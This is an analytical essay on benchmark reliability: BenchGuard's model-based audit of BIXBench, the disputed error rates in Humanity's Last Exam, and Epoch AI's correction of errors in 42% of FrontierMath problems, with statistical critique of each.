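| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 14 | 18 of 30 | 18 of 58 | $3.64 |
| All five together | 20 | 23 | 111 of 163 | 111 of 383 | $14.38 |

The headline result is that at least one of the five models exactly matched 20 of the 24 issues (83.3%). No single model found more than 13. At least two models exactly matched 15 of the issues, so only one model matched the other five. At least three models matched 11. A benchmark maintainer who wants all 20 has to read all 383 findings, nearly eight per question, although many repeat one another.

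Partial matches are easier to get than a reader might assume from the 23 out of 24. Nearly all the issues are omissions from an instruction, and Flash flagged instructions as incomplete 78 times across the 50 questions. A vague complaint that a question does not fully specify its method would partially match most of the issues.

The results also vary considerably with how the audit is run. When Tu and colleagues added summaries of how an agent had approached each task, Flash's exact matches rose from 11 to 16 and Opus's fell from 13 to 8, while the five models together rose only from 20 to 21. In a separate test with coding assistants, Codex matched 20 issues exactly by itself and Claude Code matched 14, although Claude Code had done better on ScienceAgentBench.

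### How much depends on the judge

The alignment judge that produced the headline figure was Gemini 3.0 Flash, which was also one of the auditors. Under its prompt, the judge should choose the higher rating when in doubt, which means "partial" over "unrelated", and "aligned" over "partial" if the root cause is shared.

Tu and colleagues later had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same 247 pairs. Agreement between pairs of judges on the three labels ranged from 79% to 88%, with a kappa between 0.67 and 0.81. That is fairly good agreement, but it changes the result:

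| Judge | Exact matches | Exact or partial |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 20 of 24 (83.3%) | 23 of 24 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19 of 24 (79.2%) | 24 of 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 of 24 (70.8%) | 23 of 24 |

The 83.3% is thus the highest of three defensible figures, and "71% to 83%, depending on the judge" would be a better summary. Tu and colleagues checked every exact match behind the 83.3% by hand and found none that was wrong, which is useful evidence, although they had also built the audit. Sonnet rejected at least three of the matches they accepted, so the disagreement is probably about how similar two descriptions must be to count as the same root cause. Even with a perfect judge, 24 is a small sample, and a standard 95% interval for 20 out of 24 runs from about 64% to 93%.

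According to the published percentages, GPT-5.4's 12 exactly matched issues come from only 10 exactly matching findings, and Pro, Opus and Sonnet each have one more matched issue than matching findings. The judge must have accepted some findings as exact matches for two different issues. This should not happen if every issue and every finding describes one independently fixable fault. The judge compares one finding with one issue at a time, so it can credit the same finding twice. Question bix-31-q2 is a likely case, since a finding about the missing batch correction could match both the gap in the instruction and the error in the reference answer.

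### Three disputed items

Question bix-11-q1 asks for the difference between the median "treeness" of fungi and animals. (Treeness is the share of an evolutionary tree's total branch length that lies on its internal branches.) The revision specified that the answer should be a decimal proportion, not a percentage. Tu and colleagues consider this arguably unnecessary because the language model that scores answers already accepted both. They present BenchGuard's partial match on this item as appropriate restraint. If the item is not a defect, the list should have 23 issues, and the headline figure would rise to 20 out of 23, or 87%.

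Phylo's change is still defensible, because a model judge that accepts both formats today may not after an update, and the added sentence removes that risk. Whether the original wording was a defect depends on whether the term covers problems that have not yet caused a correct answer to be marked wrong.

Question bix-53-q5 asks about "all significantly differentially expressed genes", meaning genes whose activity differs between two groups of samples. The reference program drops two samples, KL3 and WL3, before the analysis, but the question does not mention this. All five models flagged the removal as high severity. Phylo did not revise the question.

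Tu and colleagues suggest that the experts overlooked it because the program's author knew of a methodological reason for the removal. But the experts did not write the program, so solution fixation explains its author's omission better than the experts' oversight. Phylo also knew about this type of fault, since its own account lists samples removed on "unstated discretion" among BIXBench's wrong reference answers. Its reviewers may have missed this instance, or thought that a competent analyst would drop the two samples as outliers. They would have left the question unrevised in either case, so the expert revision set doesn't show whether this was an error or a deliberate judgment.

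The reviewers may also have lacked some of the necessary expertise. Shao, Zhang and colleagues' *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026), which describes another company's audit of all 205 questions, notes that a computing expert can confirm that the code runs without being able to tell whether the comparison makes scientific sense. A biologist may be able to judge the comparison but not check the code.

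Question bix-54-q7 involves fitting a smooth curve to measurements of swarming bacteria in mixtures of two strains. The question used the ambiguous term "frequency ratio", which Phylo clarified to mean the proportion of strain 287. In a mixture with one part of strain 287 and three parts of the other strain, the ratio is 0.33 and the proportion is 0.25. None of the five models reported the ambiguity, with or without summaries of an agent's work. It is the only issue that the audit missed entirely, although this result depends on the judge, because GPT-5.4 found a partial match when it acted as judge.

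The models may have missed the ambiguity because BenchGuard is designed to find differences between the parts of a task, and "frequency ratio" has two meanings but contradicts nothing else in the task. BenchGuard's prompt also discourages complaints about details that a model could discover in the data files, which might have suppressed this complaint.

The same question also shows that a revision can be incomplete. Phylo fixed three faults in it: the ambiguous ratio, the unstated flexibility of the curve and the unstated software. Shao and colleagues found that a reference notebook for what appears to be the same swarming data omits the two pure-strain measurements before fitting the curve, without instruction or explanation. None of the 24 issues covers this omission.

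### The 272 findings that matched nothing

Of the 383 findings, 272 matched no issue on the list. Of those 272, 52 concerned the 17 revised questions and 220 concerned the 33 questions that Phylo left unchanged. The published alignment figures exclude the 220. On the revised questions, 68% of the findings matched an issue at least partially, compared with 29% across all 50 questions.

The 29% would be a fair estimate of precision only if the 33 unchanged questions had no defects, which Phylo never claimed. Phylo deliberately left some questions loosely worded. An audit may correctly flag a missing detail in one of these, even if Phylo is right that an expert could supply it. The reviewers may also have overlooked other faults, and their stated criteria did not cover scoring, where some of the faults were. *BixBench-Verified-50*, the data card for the subset, describes a file with notes on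 what Phylo changed and why. To count false alarms, researchers would also need a verdict on each unchanged question.

In the revised version of their paper, Tu and colleagues sorted the 272 findings themselves:

| Group | Findings |
|---|---|
| General complaints about scoring, with no demonstrated harm | 112 |
| Disputes over a defensible scientific choice | 48 |
| Requests for information that the task environment already supplies | 44 |
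| Valid clarifications that do not affect the score | 44 |
| Concrete contradictions that could change the answer | 24 |

The last group reduces to five possible defects, since several models reported the same ones:

- In bix-26-q3, the question asks for genes filtered by adjusted *p*-value (a measure of significance corrected for the number of tests), but the reference program filters only by the size of the change.
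- In bix-37-q4, the scoring code removes a minus sign, so it could confuse a negative number with a positive one.
- In bix-51-q8, the range of accepted answers has its limits in the wrong order.
- In bix-52-q6, the question is about the jackdaw, but the reference answer resembles a result for the zebra finch.
- In bix-53-q5, the program drops KL3 and WL3.

All five possible defects are in questions that Phylo left unchanged. Four of the auditing models each contributed five of the 24 findings and Flash contributed four, which suggests that nearly every model found nearly all five. The models seem to agree more on these than on the experts' 24 issues, of which a majority of the models exactly matched only 11.

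Shao and colleagues provide some outside support for BenchGuard's finding on the jackdaw question. In BIXBench's data on the two birds, they found that the file of chromosome lengths labeled as zebra finch is identical to the jackdaw file, and that some results labeled as zebra finch come from jackdaw quantities. That isn't exactly the fault BenchGuard reported, but it confirms that somebody mixed up the species. Phylo had revised two other questions about the same data, so its reviewers had looked at this material at least twice.

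Evidence that the five possible defects affect scores is weaker. K-Dense, which sells a competing agent, ran it on BixBench-Verified-50 and scored 45 out of 50. None of the five wrong answers it published was to these five questions, so its agent gave the expected answer to all of them, including those about the jackdaw and the data without KL3 and WL3. The faults may not change the final answers enough to matter, or the agent may have made the same unstated choices as the reference program. The downloadable data folders include the reference notebooks, so an agent with access to a whole folder could also copy them. K-Dense may also have used different scoring code. Tu and colleagues call the five "strong possible inconsistencies" and do not count them as confirmed defects, which seems right. Running each reference program with and without the disputed step would settle some of them.

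Two of K-Dense's errors show narrow scoring in questions that Phylo did revise. K-Dense answered 5.831 to bix-43-q2 and was marked wrong because the question requires an exact text match with 5.81. In bix-27-q5 it answered 56.47, just outside the accepted range of 55 to 56. Either difference could come from a real error in the analysis, but differences this small could also come from software versions.

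The sorting gives a rough estimate of BenchGuard's precision on BIXBench. If the 111 matching findings and the 24 contradictions are all correct, 135 of the 383 findings describe a defect, or 35%. If the 44 harmless clarifications also count, precision is 47%. Both figures rely on a quick review by the audit's builders, who report spending under an hour per benchmark on sorting. That is about 13 seconds per finding, enough to dismiss an obviously generic complaint but not to rerun an analysis.

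Whether a finding counts as a defect or a "defensible scientific choice" also depends partly on what Phylo decided to revise. Phylo revised bix-49-q4 to say that the analysis must account for sex, so a finding that the original question omitted this requirement counts as an exact match. The same finding about a question that Phylo left unchanged could easily be among the 48 disputes.

### How independent was the review?

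Phylo did not build BIXBench, so its reviewers had no reputation to protect when they criticized the questions. They also finished before the first BenchGuard paper appeared in April 2026, and there is no sign that they saw its findings. In both respects their revisions are a better standard than the ScienceAgentBench authors' confirmations.

The revisions were not independent of the people who built the audit. Tu and colleagues describe them as the work of "independent domain experts", but at least three of the paper's six authors list Phylo as their affiliation, including Yuanhao Qu, a corresponding author. The code example on the BixBench-Verified-50 data card loads the questions from an account named "yuanhaoqu", so Qu probably helped prepare the revisions as well as the audit tested against them.

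People who knew the revisions could have influenced the audit. This is more plausible than anyone adjusting the list to suit BenchGuard, which would have been difficult in February if the audit came later. BenchGuard's prompt names methods, thresholds and covariates (additional variables that an analysis adjusts for) as examples of omissions worth reporting, and several of the 24 issues are omissions of these kinds. They are common omissions in bioinformatics, so this may be a coincidence. But Tu and colleagues also refined their defect categories on BIXBench and wrote the 24 issue descriptions that the judge compared with the audit's findings. A cleaner test would use revisions that nobody on the audit team had seen until the findings were final.

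Phylo also has a commercial interest in the revisions, since it uses the subset to advertise Biomni Lab. Its staff started from questions that agents had answered incorrectly, so they were more likely to notice faults that lowered agents' scores than faults that gave agents undeserved credit. A reviewer with a commercial interest could also be quicker to call a question ambiguous when their own company's product has failed it. The scores show little sign of crude favoritism, though. Edison Analysis, a competitor, gained almost as much on the subset as Biomni Lab did, and K-Dense's agent later scored slightly higher than Biomni Lab.

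### Why the scores rose

| Agent | All 205 original questions | BixBench-Verified-50 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomni Lab | 52.2% | 88.7% | 36.5 |
| Edison Analysis | 42.4% | 78.0% | 35.6 |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 39.5% | 65.3% | 25.8 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK (GPT-5.2) | 38.5% | 61.3% | 22.8 |

Phylo concluded from these scores that flaws in the original benchmark caused a meaningful share of the failures on it. The defects Phylo documented make that believable, but the increase in scores does not show how large that share is. Phylo chose which 50 questions to keep as well as repairing 17, so the two columns cover different questions.

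Revisions alone cannot explain Biomni Lab's gain of 36.5 points. The 17 revised questions make up 34% of the 50-question subset, so even if the agent had failed all of them before and passed all of them afterward, its score would have risen by only 34 points. The text and answers of the other 33 questions did not change. Biomni Lab's 88.7% on the subset corresponds to about 44.3 correct answers. At most 17 of those were on revised questions, so at least 27.3 were on unchanged ones. Biomni Lab therefore scored at least about 83% on the unchanged questions, compared with 52.2% on the whole benchmark.

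The unchanged questions must therefore be much easier for Biomni Lab than the average BIXBench question. This is presumably in part because Phylo removed faulty questions, which is a legitimate correction. But the sample may also have been easier by chance, or the reviewers may have removed some questions that were sound but difficult. Phylo could separate the effects of repair and selection by running the same agents on the original versions of these 50 questions. The difference between that score and the 88.7% would be the effect of repair, and the rest of the gap would come from selection.

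Later results on the unrepaired benchmark suggest that many of the February failures were due to the agents rather than to flaws in the benchmark. Shao and colleagues report that their agent, Bioinfoysis, answered 169 of the original 205 questions correctly (82.4%), so at most 17.6% can be impossible to answer as originally written and scored. Biomni Lab had failed 47.8%, so at least 30% of all the questions were ones that Biomni Lab failed and Bioinfoysis later answered as expected.

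Some of those questions may still have been defective, because an agent can learn a benchmark's unstated conventions. Shao and colleagues used their own audit of BIXBench to write the instructions that guide Bioinfoysis, and they kept "compatibility notes" for questions that require special conventions. They modified 67 of the 205 questions as a result of that audit. Since Bioinfoysis failed only 36 of the originals, it gave the expected answer to at least 31 questions that its developers thought needed changing.

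## Humanity's Last Exam: outside reviewers and the authors reach different error rates

In July 2025 FutureHouse, the research organization behind BIXBench, reported that published research contradicts 29% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a widely used test of expert knowledge. The exam's organizers then had experts review similar questions and found an error rate of about 18%, or 25% if one expert's objection is enough to count a question as wrong. A team at Alibaba later reviewed the whole exam.

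### Five minutes per answer

HLE has 2,500 questions, of which 41% are in mathematics, 11% in biology and medicine and 7% in chemistry. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, organized it. Their paper in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), describes how they collected questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics and people with graduate degrees. Each contributor supplied a question, a short reference answer and an explanation of the solution. The best 50 questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each.

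Several leading models attempted each question before a contributor could submit it. A short-answer question went forward only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could go forward even if one model got it right, because that model might have guessed. Out of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant field then gave each question one to three reviews and suggested improvements. In a second round, organizers and reviewers chose which questions to include.

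According to the *Nature* paper, reviewers concentrated on whether a question followed the guidelines, and checking the answer was secondary. The instructions in the preprint by Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), *Humanity's Last Exam*, let reviewers skip verifying an answer if that would take more than five minutes, and put the average review at three to five minutes. Some later accounts wrongly describe the five-minute threshold as a ban on spending longer. The organizers relied on a bug bounty after release to catch wrong answers.

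Saving time here was risky because the model test lets through questions with wrong reference answers. If the reference answer is wrong, a model that solves the question correctly is marked wrong, and the question passes. Suppose that 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong reference answer. Nearly all of those 3,500 would pass, and they would make up about 27% of the 13,000 that passed. The 5% is invented, and one question could account for several attempts, but even careful contributors could have produced a set with many errors this way.

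The organizers looked for errors before release. They recruited students from top US universities to solve a sample of 200 questions in full, removed or revised questions with the kinds of errors found, and repeated the process on 200 new ones. Organizers, contributors and students discussed each reported error until they agreed. The organizers' final estimate was an "expert disagreement rate" of 15.4% for the public questions. The preprint instead describes samples of 300 questions and expert reviewers, so the details are uncertain. A rate of 15.4% also doesn't correspond to a whole number of questions out of 200 or 300, so some questions may have been left out of the calculation.

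### FutureHouse's audit

FutureHouse builds AI agents that search scientific literature, and it noticed the errors while testing its agents on HLE. Like Phylo with BIXBench, it therefore started with questions that could lower its own product's score.

The audit covered the 321 chemistry and biology questions without images. FutureHouse used Crow, an agent built on its open-source system PaperQA2, to search for published evidence against each answer and its rationale. Independent subject experts checked part of the set. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that about 30% of the answers were directly contradicted by peer-reviewed literature, about 50% were supported, and about 20% were "nuanced", meaning that the verdict depends on interpretation. FutureHouse's exact figure for contradicted answers was 29 ± 3.7%, which it labeled a 95% confidence interval. It also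 released HLE Bio/Chem Gold, a subset of questions that had passed review by both Crow and the human experts.

The ±3.7-point interval is hard to reproduce. The usual formula for a proportion gives a 95% interval of ±5.0 points for 321 questions, and getting ±3.7 would take about 580. But 3.7 points is almost exactly one standard error for a sample of 150, since √(0.29 × 0.71 / 150) = 0.037. Plausibly, the experts judged about 150 questions and somebody mislabeled the standard error as a 95% interval. The real interval would then be about ±7 points, or 22% to 36%, narrowing to about 24% to 34% after a correction for having checked nearly half of a finite set. With that correction, about 207 checked questions would also give ±3.7, in which case the label is right. None of these intervals accounts for mistakes by the experts or by Crow.

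The meaning of the 29% is also less clear than the headlines suggested. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* describes the answers as incorrect or misleading, whereas FutureHouse counted answers that conflict with published evidence. A published paper can be wrong or concern slightly different conditions, and an agent sent to look for contradictions may find some that a specialist would dismiss. However, the 29% excludes the nuanced questions. A question whose correct answer depends on the reader's interpretation has a defective instruction, even if the reference answer is defensible. If all the nuanced questions had this fault, the defect rate would be about 50%.

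### The ampule and the snakefly

One disputed question asks how long a pharmacist may use a single-dose ampule of a drug after it is punctured in a sterile environment, a limit called the "beyond-use date". The reference answer is one hour. In the rationale, the contributor cites chapter 797 of the United States Pharmacopeia, the American standard for preparing sterile drugs, and acknowledges that immediate use is best practice.

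FutureHouse read the same chapter and concluded that the one-hour limit applies to single-dose vials and not to ampules, whose contents the pharmacist must use immediately. An independent expert agreed. FutureHouse also found a likely source of the mistake, a slide on a California pharmacy regulator's website that could be misread as applying the limit to ampules too.

FutureHouse has the better case. Both sides cite the same document, and the distinction between vials and ampules makes practical sense, because a vial's rubber stopper closes again after a needle is removed, while a sealed glass ampule stays open once its neck is snapped off. The word "puncture" in the question suggests that the contributor was thinking of vials. The error may also reward bad research, since FutureHouse observed that search-based AI tools often find the slide and give the expected answer of one hour.

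In another question, the contributor asked what adult snakeflies, a group of predatory insects, have been recorded eating. The options include nectar, fungus, several foods from New Zealand, and combinations of these. The reference answer is nectar alone. The contributor reasoned that several papers record snakeflies feeding on nectar, and that the New Zealand foods are impossible because nobody has ever found a snakefly there. (People did introduce snakeflies to New Zealand around 1900, but the insects did not become established.)

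FutureHouse could not find the records of snakeflies drinking nectar. It cited a study of the stomach contents of snakeflies and their relatives, which found aphids and occasionally pollen, but no nectar. It also cited a review that mentions nectar feeding only in related insects. FutureHouse conceded that someone might have seen a snakefly drink nectar and recorded it somewhere hard to search.

The evidence of an error is weaker here than in the ampule case, because FutureHouse showed only that the literature it searched doesn't support the answer, not that the answer is false. The organizers also offer a general defense that fits this question. They write that some HLE multiple-choice questions are meant to have a most plausible option, and that some outside reviewers instead looked for sources that would support the answer without the options. Someone who rules out the New Zealand foods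 is left with nectar and fungus, and nectar is the better guess. But the question asks what people have recorded, and HLE's own rules call for unambiguous answers that experts in the field accept. If the contributor produced one of the "several papers", that would settle the dispute.

### The organizers' second review

The organizers responded with a revised preprint in September 2025, and the *Nature* paper reports the same results. Experts had reviewed a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions, with a disagreement rate of about 18%. The organizers say the rate rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question, which they consider close to FutureHouse's method and result. They do not report how many questions the experts reviewed. If it was 100, the 95% interval around 18% would be about ±7.5 points.

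The organizers prefer the lower figure because single reviewers miss things. In several cases, one reviewer confirmed the reference answer with a decades-old paper or a basic concept that the others had overlooked. They conclude that a fair review needs several experts and a chance for the contributor to reply.

An invented example shows the effect of the counting rule. Suppose that 18 of 100 questions are defective. Each reviewer has an 80% chance of objecting to a defective question and a 10% chance of objecting to a sound one, and the reviewers' mistakes are independent.

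| Rule for flagging a question | Defective questions flagged (of 18) | Sound questions flagged (of 82) | Reported error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, who objects | 14.4 | 8.2 | 23% |
| Three reviewers, at least one objects | 17.9 | 22.2 | 40% |
| Three reviewers, at least two object | 16.1 | 2.3 | 18% |
| Three reviewers, all object | 9.2 | 0.1 | 9% |

The reported error rate ranges from 9% to 40%, although the questions and the reviewers' skill are the same in every row. When one objection is enough to flag a question, more than half of the flagged questions are sound. Requiring all three reviewers to object removes almost every false alarm but misses half of the defects. An error rate therefore means little unless the researchers also state how many people read each question and how many had to object.

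The organizers' 25% is ambiguous. They attribute it to "a single-reviewer methodology", but they also describe flagging a question when one expert dissents. If several experts read each question and any dissent counted, the 25% corresponds to the second row of the table, and a reviewer working alone would normally have flagged fewer questions. FutureHouse's 29% would then be harder to explain by its method. If only one reviewer read each question, the 25% corresponds to the first row, and comparing it with FutureHouse's 29% is more reasonable, at least if FutureHouse's experts also worked alone.

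If the figures are taken at face value, the counting rule explains 7 of the 11 percentage points between 18% and 29%. Chance could explain the other 4, since 25% is inside the wider intervals calculated above for FutureHouse's figure. The two reviews also covered different questions, because the organizers included health and FutureHouse excluded questions with images.

In practice the organizers used discussion as well as votes, which let the lone reviewer who knew the old paper persuade the others instead of being outvoted. But discussion mostly lowers the estimated error rate. In the audits before release, a question was discussed only after someone had flagged it, so contributors could get false alarms withdrawn, but the discussions did not bring up errors that nobody had noticed. Contributors also have a reason to defend their answers, as the ScienceAgentBench authors did, which here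 included prize money and co-authorship of the paper.

The organizers also argue that some questions deliberately draw on contributors' own laboratory work so that models cannot find the answers online. A literature search might wrongly count such an answer as contradicted or unsupported. This is a fair objection to relying on Crow alone, but outsiders find it difficult to test because only the contributor can vouch for the answer, ideally with a lab record that other experts can inspect.

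The disagreement rate counts answers that reviewers still reject after hearing the contributor's side. A question with such an answer probably has a defect. If 18% of reference answers are wrong, a model that answers everything correctly scores 82% on those questions. At 29%, it scores 71%. The organizers plan to move users to HLE-Rolling, a regularly updated version, once models approach this ceiling.

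### HLE-Verified

In February 2026, researchers at Alibaba released *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a revision of all 2,500 questions. They used two outside suppliers to recruit experts, most of whom had master's degrees or doctorates in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine or computer science. Alibaba's internal experts made the final decisions, and reviewers with doctoral-level expertise examined the contentious cases.

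The first stage was meant to find questions usable as they stood. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its rationale separately. Several leading models also attempted each question eight times, and a program compared their answers with the reference answer. Internal experts then certified a question only if they found positive reasons to think both it and its answer were sound.

In the second stage, two expert teams independently proposed repairs to questions that seemed fixable without changing what they test. Models also proposed repairs, and the internal experts chose among the proposals or combined them. Questions that the experts could not settle went into an "uncertain" group, along with many questions from fields where correctness is harder to establish, such as the humanities.

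| Outcome | Questions | Share of HLE |
|---|---|---|
| Certified without changes | 668 | 26.7% |
| Repaired and certified | 1,143 | 45.7% |
| Uncertain | 689 | 27.6% |

It would be easy to read this table as showing that nearly half of HLE was wrong. But the 1,143 include questions where only the rationale needed repair, and the rationale plays no part in scoring. The scores allow an estimate of how many repairs mattered. Zhai and colleagues tested models on the text-only questions, both overall and on those where they had changed the question or the answer:

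| Model | All questions, original | All questions, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
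| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The questions that stayed the same should contribute almost nothing to a model's overall gain. Dividing the overall gain by the gain on the changed questions therefore gives the share of questions that changed. For GPT-5.2, the result is 9.95/38.04, or 26%. It is also 26% for four other models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two. So about a quarter of the text-only questions had a change to the question or the answer, and roughly four in ten of all the repairs probably affected only the rationale. The 26% is not a rate of wrong answers, because some changes only corrected notation. In computer science, formatting accounted for 95% of the faults in question wording.

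All the models scored higher, and their ranking on the full exam did not change. Alibaba develops the Qwen models, but Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained about as much as its competitors.

The higher scores are weaker evidence for the repairs than they seem. On the revised exam, Grok got 43% of the changed questions right but only about 24% of the unchanged ones. This gap could arise even if the repairs are correct, because a question with a wrong reference answer could pass HLE's original model test without being difficult and should become easy once someone corrects the answer. But models also helped select and repair these questions. Under the published prompts, one model proposes a corrected answer after reading earlier models' responses, and another chooses among three candidate repairs. The researchers treated this output as advice to the experts. If it swayed them, some reference answers will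 have moved toward the answers models tend to give, which would raise scores even where the models are wrong.

One of the published expert repairs is itself open to dispute. The question concerns speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes words and a larger target model accepts or rejects them. It asks for the expected acceptance rate when an engineer uses the same model in both roles as a sanity check. The original answer was "less than 1", because graphics chips carry out the two models' calculations with different routines, and the results differ slightly. The Alibaba experts changed it to exactly 1, because the acceptance probability is the smaller of 1 and the ratio of the two models' probabilities, which is 1 for identical models.

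The revised answer is correct for the algorithm, and the original describes what an engineer might well see when running it, which is the sort of hands-on knowledge the organizers wanted HLE to include. Zhai and colleagues classify the original answer as incorrect, but specifying whether the question concerns the theory or a real machine could have repaired it instead. Other repairs are more clear-cut. In a medical question about a complete palsy of the oculomotor nerve, which moves the eye, the experts changed the location of the damage from the reticular formation to the midbrain, where the nerve originates.

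### Between 18% and 29%

HLE-Verified offers some support for the higher estimate in biology. Zhai and colleagues judged 38.2% of the answers invalid among the biology and medicine questions that did not pass the first stage unchanged. Across all subjects, 73% of questions did not pass unchanged. If the rate was the same for biology and medicine, about 28% of the category's answers were invalid (0.382 × 0.73), almost the same as FutureHouse's figure. The result would match the organizers' 18% if only 47% of the biology and medicine questions had not passed unchanged. That is possible, so the calculation favors FutureHouse's estimate but does not refute the organizers'. The category also includes medicine and questions with images, so it is closer to the organizers' subset than to FutureHouse's.

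The dispute over the counting rule remains unresolved because the Alibaba experts used another rule. They certified a question only when they had positive evidence that it was sound, and they put questions they doubted in the uncertain group. In the organizers' review, a question counted as disputed only if reviewers maintained an objection to it. The share of sound questions in HLE could be from 27%, the share certified unchanged, to well over 70%, depending on how many of the uncertain questions are sound and how many of the repairs were needed.

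Results from physics suggest that other reviewers could resolve much of this uncertainty. Zhai and colleagues found fewer than 30% of the physics answers in their problematic group valid, but labeled most of the rest uncertain rather than wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of how well models' physics reasoning holds up, closely reviewed 99 HLE questions that require several steps of reasoning and found the reference answer incorrect or physically impossible in 16 of them (16%, 95% interval about 10% to 25%). The researchers later dropped 11 questions, some because they were ill-posed or inconsistent, including three set in imaginary universes whose rules were too vague to give a single answer. They had already excluded questions that test only factual recall, so the 16% may not apply to the rest of HLE's physics questions.

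Comparing verdicts on individual questions would clarify the chemistry and biology dispute more than another overall percentage would. FutureHouse and Alibaba both worked from the public questions and released the ones they considered sound. Researchers could check how many questions in FutureHouse's Gold subset the Alibaba experts gave new answers to, and give those questions to specialists who had seen neither verdict. The organizers could add their reviewers' individual votes on the subset behind the 18%, which would also show whether the 25% came from one reviewer per question or from counting every question that any of several reviewers objected to.

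## FrontierMath: the benchmark's owner audits and corrects its own problems

FutureHouse and Alibaba could audit Humanity's Last Exam because its questions are public. FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, is almost entirely private, so its owner, the research organization Epoch AI, audited it. In June 2026 Epoch announced that it had addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Its earlier estimates of the error rate had ranged from 5% to 10%.

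Epoch worked with more than 60 mathematicians on the problems in *FrontierMath*, which typically take a specialist hours or days (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024). The model under test submits a short Python function that returns its answer, often a large integer or an exact symbolic expression, and a script compares this with the reference answer. Reviewers checked that a solver would have less than a 1% chance of guessing correctly. The version that Epoch audited had 350 problems, with 300 in Tiers 1–3 (undergraduate to advanced graduate level) and 50 in Tier 4 (research level). Epoch has published twelve problems.

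### What Epoch disclosed about the audit

On May 11, 2026, Epoch posted a notice on the benchmark's page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed that most of these findings were valid and promised corrected scores after "a thorough human review". Version 2 followed on June 12. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists the corrections and removals:

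| | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Problems left | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 | 38% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 | 42% |

The 42% therefore includes the removed problems. Epoch corrected 39%.

In these announcements, Epoch did not say whether the human reviewers were the problems' writers, its own staff or other mathematicians. It also did not explain who wrote the corrected answers, or what happened when a writer disagreed with a reviewer. Some of the difficult cases may have ended in removal. Epoch removed 7 of the 19 faulty problems in Tier 4 but only 5 of the 128 in Tiers 1–3, presumably because research-level problems are harder to repair.

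The human review ended with 147 faulty problems, while the models had flagged about 117 (a third of 350) in May. At least 30 or so of the faulty problems were therefore missing from the May findings, and more if reviewers rejected some of those findings. The models may not have finished by then, since Epoch described the review as still under way. The June count could also include errors that Epoch would not have called fatal, though its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), describes them as "small but critical". If people found the extra errors themselves, the models had found at most about 80% of the final list by May. The models' precision is also hard to estimate, because Epoch did not report how many findings the reviewers rejected.

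### Why the first reviews missed so much

Expert mathematicians had peer-reviewed every problem, checking the answer and looking for ambiguities. Epoch then arranged second reviews of a random subsample, and Besiroglu and colleagues reported that about 1 in 20 problems needed correction. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) puts the original estimate at 7%. By then Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems, but it assumed 10% to be conservative.

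An unlucky sample can't explain the difference. If 42% of the problems had errors and the second reviewers caught every one, a sample of only 20 would show one error or none about once in 3,500 tries. The second reviewers must have missed most of the errors, perhaps seven out of eight. (The benchmark was smaller in 2024, and the problems added later may have been worse, but they would have had to be much worse.)

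The main reason is probably that the problems are so hard. To confirm an answer independently, a reviewer has to solve the problem, which can take days, and few people have the right specialty. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist who looked at some of the research-level problems, said they "were all not really in my area" and that he had no idea how to solve them. Reading the author's solution is much quicker, but a reader who follows the main idea can easily miss a lost sign near the end. The newsletter essay *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall* attributes many of the corrected errors to lost signs, off-by-one slips and faulty checking code, though it cites no source for this. As with Humanity's Last Exam, more reviewers per problem would have helped only if they had redone the mathematics.

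Models in 2024 were also too weak to expose the errors. None solved more than 2% of the problems, so a problem with a wrong reference answer looked like one that was too hard. Once models can solve most of the sound problems, a wrong reference answer stands out, particularly when several models agree on a different one. Models are very unlikely to reach the same twelve-digit number by chance, although they may share a mistake or a misreading.

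This had already happened on a small scale in January 2026, when Epoch found an error in the statement of a public problem called PLD1. Several models had answered 281718171540, which was the right answer to the problem as written, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

The low error estimates also affected Epoch AI's conclusions about AI. In October 2025, Epoch pooled all its test runs and found that models had solved 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 at least once, or 57%. It estimated that further runs would raise this to no more than 70%. It attributed 10 of the remaining 30 percentage points to errors and concluded that 20% of the problems were probably too hard for the models of the time. But with errors in 43% of the problems in Tiers 1–3, faulty problems could account for the whole 30%. Epoch had also run GPT-5 another 100 times on each of ten unsolved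 problems without success. This could be because the problems were too hard for GPT-5 or because their reference answers were wrong.

However, correct solutions to some of the faulty problems probably still passed, for example because a model resolved an ambiguity the same way as the author. Only 172 problems in Tiers 1–3 needed no correction or removal. If models could pass only those, they would have had to solve at least 165 of them by October 2025. That is unlikely, because the best single run at that time solved only 29% of the private set.

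### Higher scores, similar rankings

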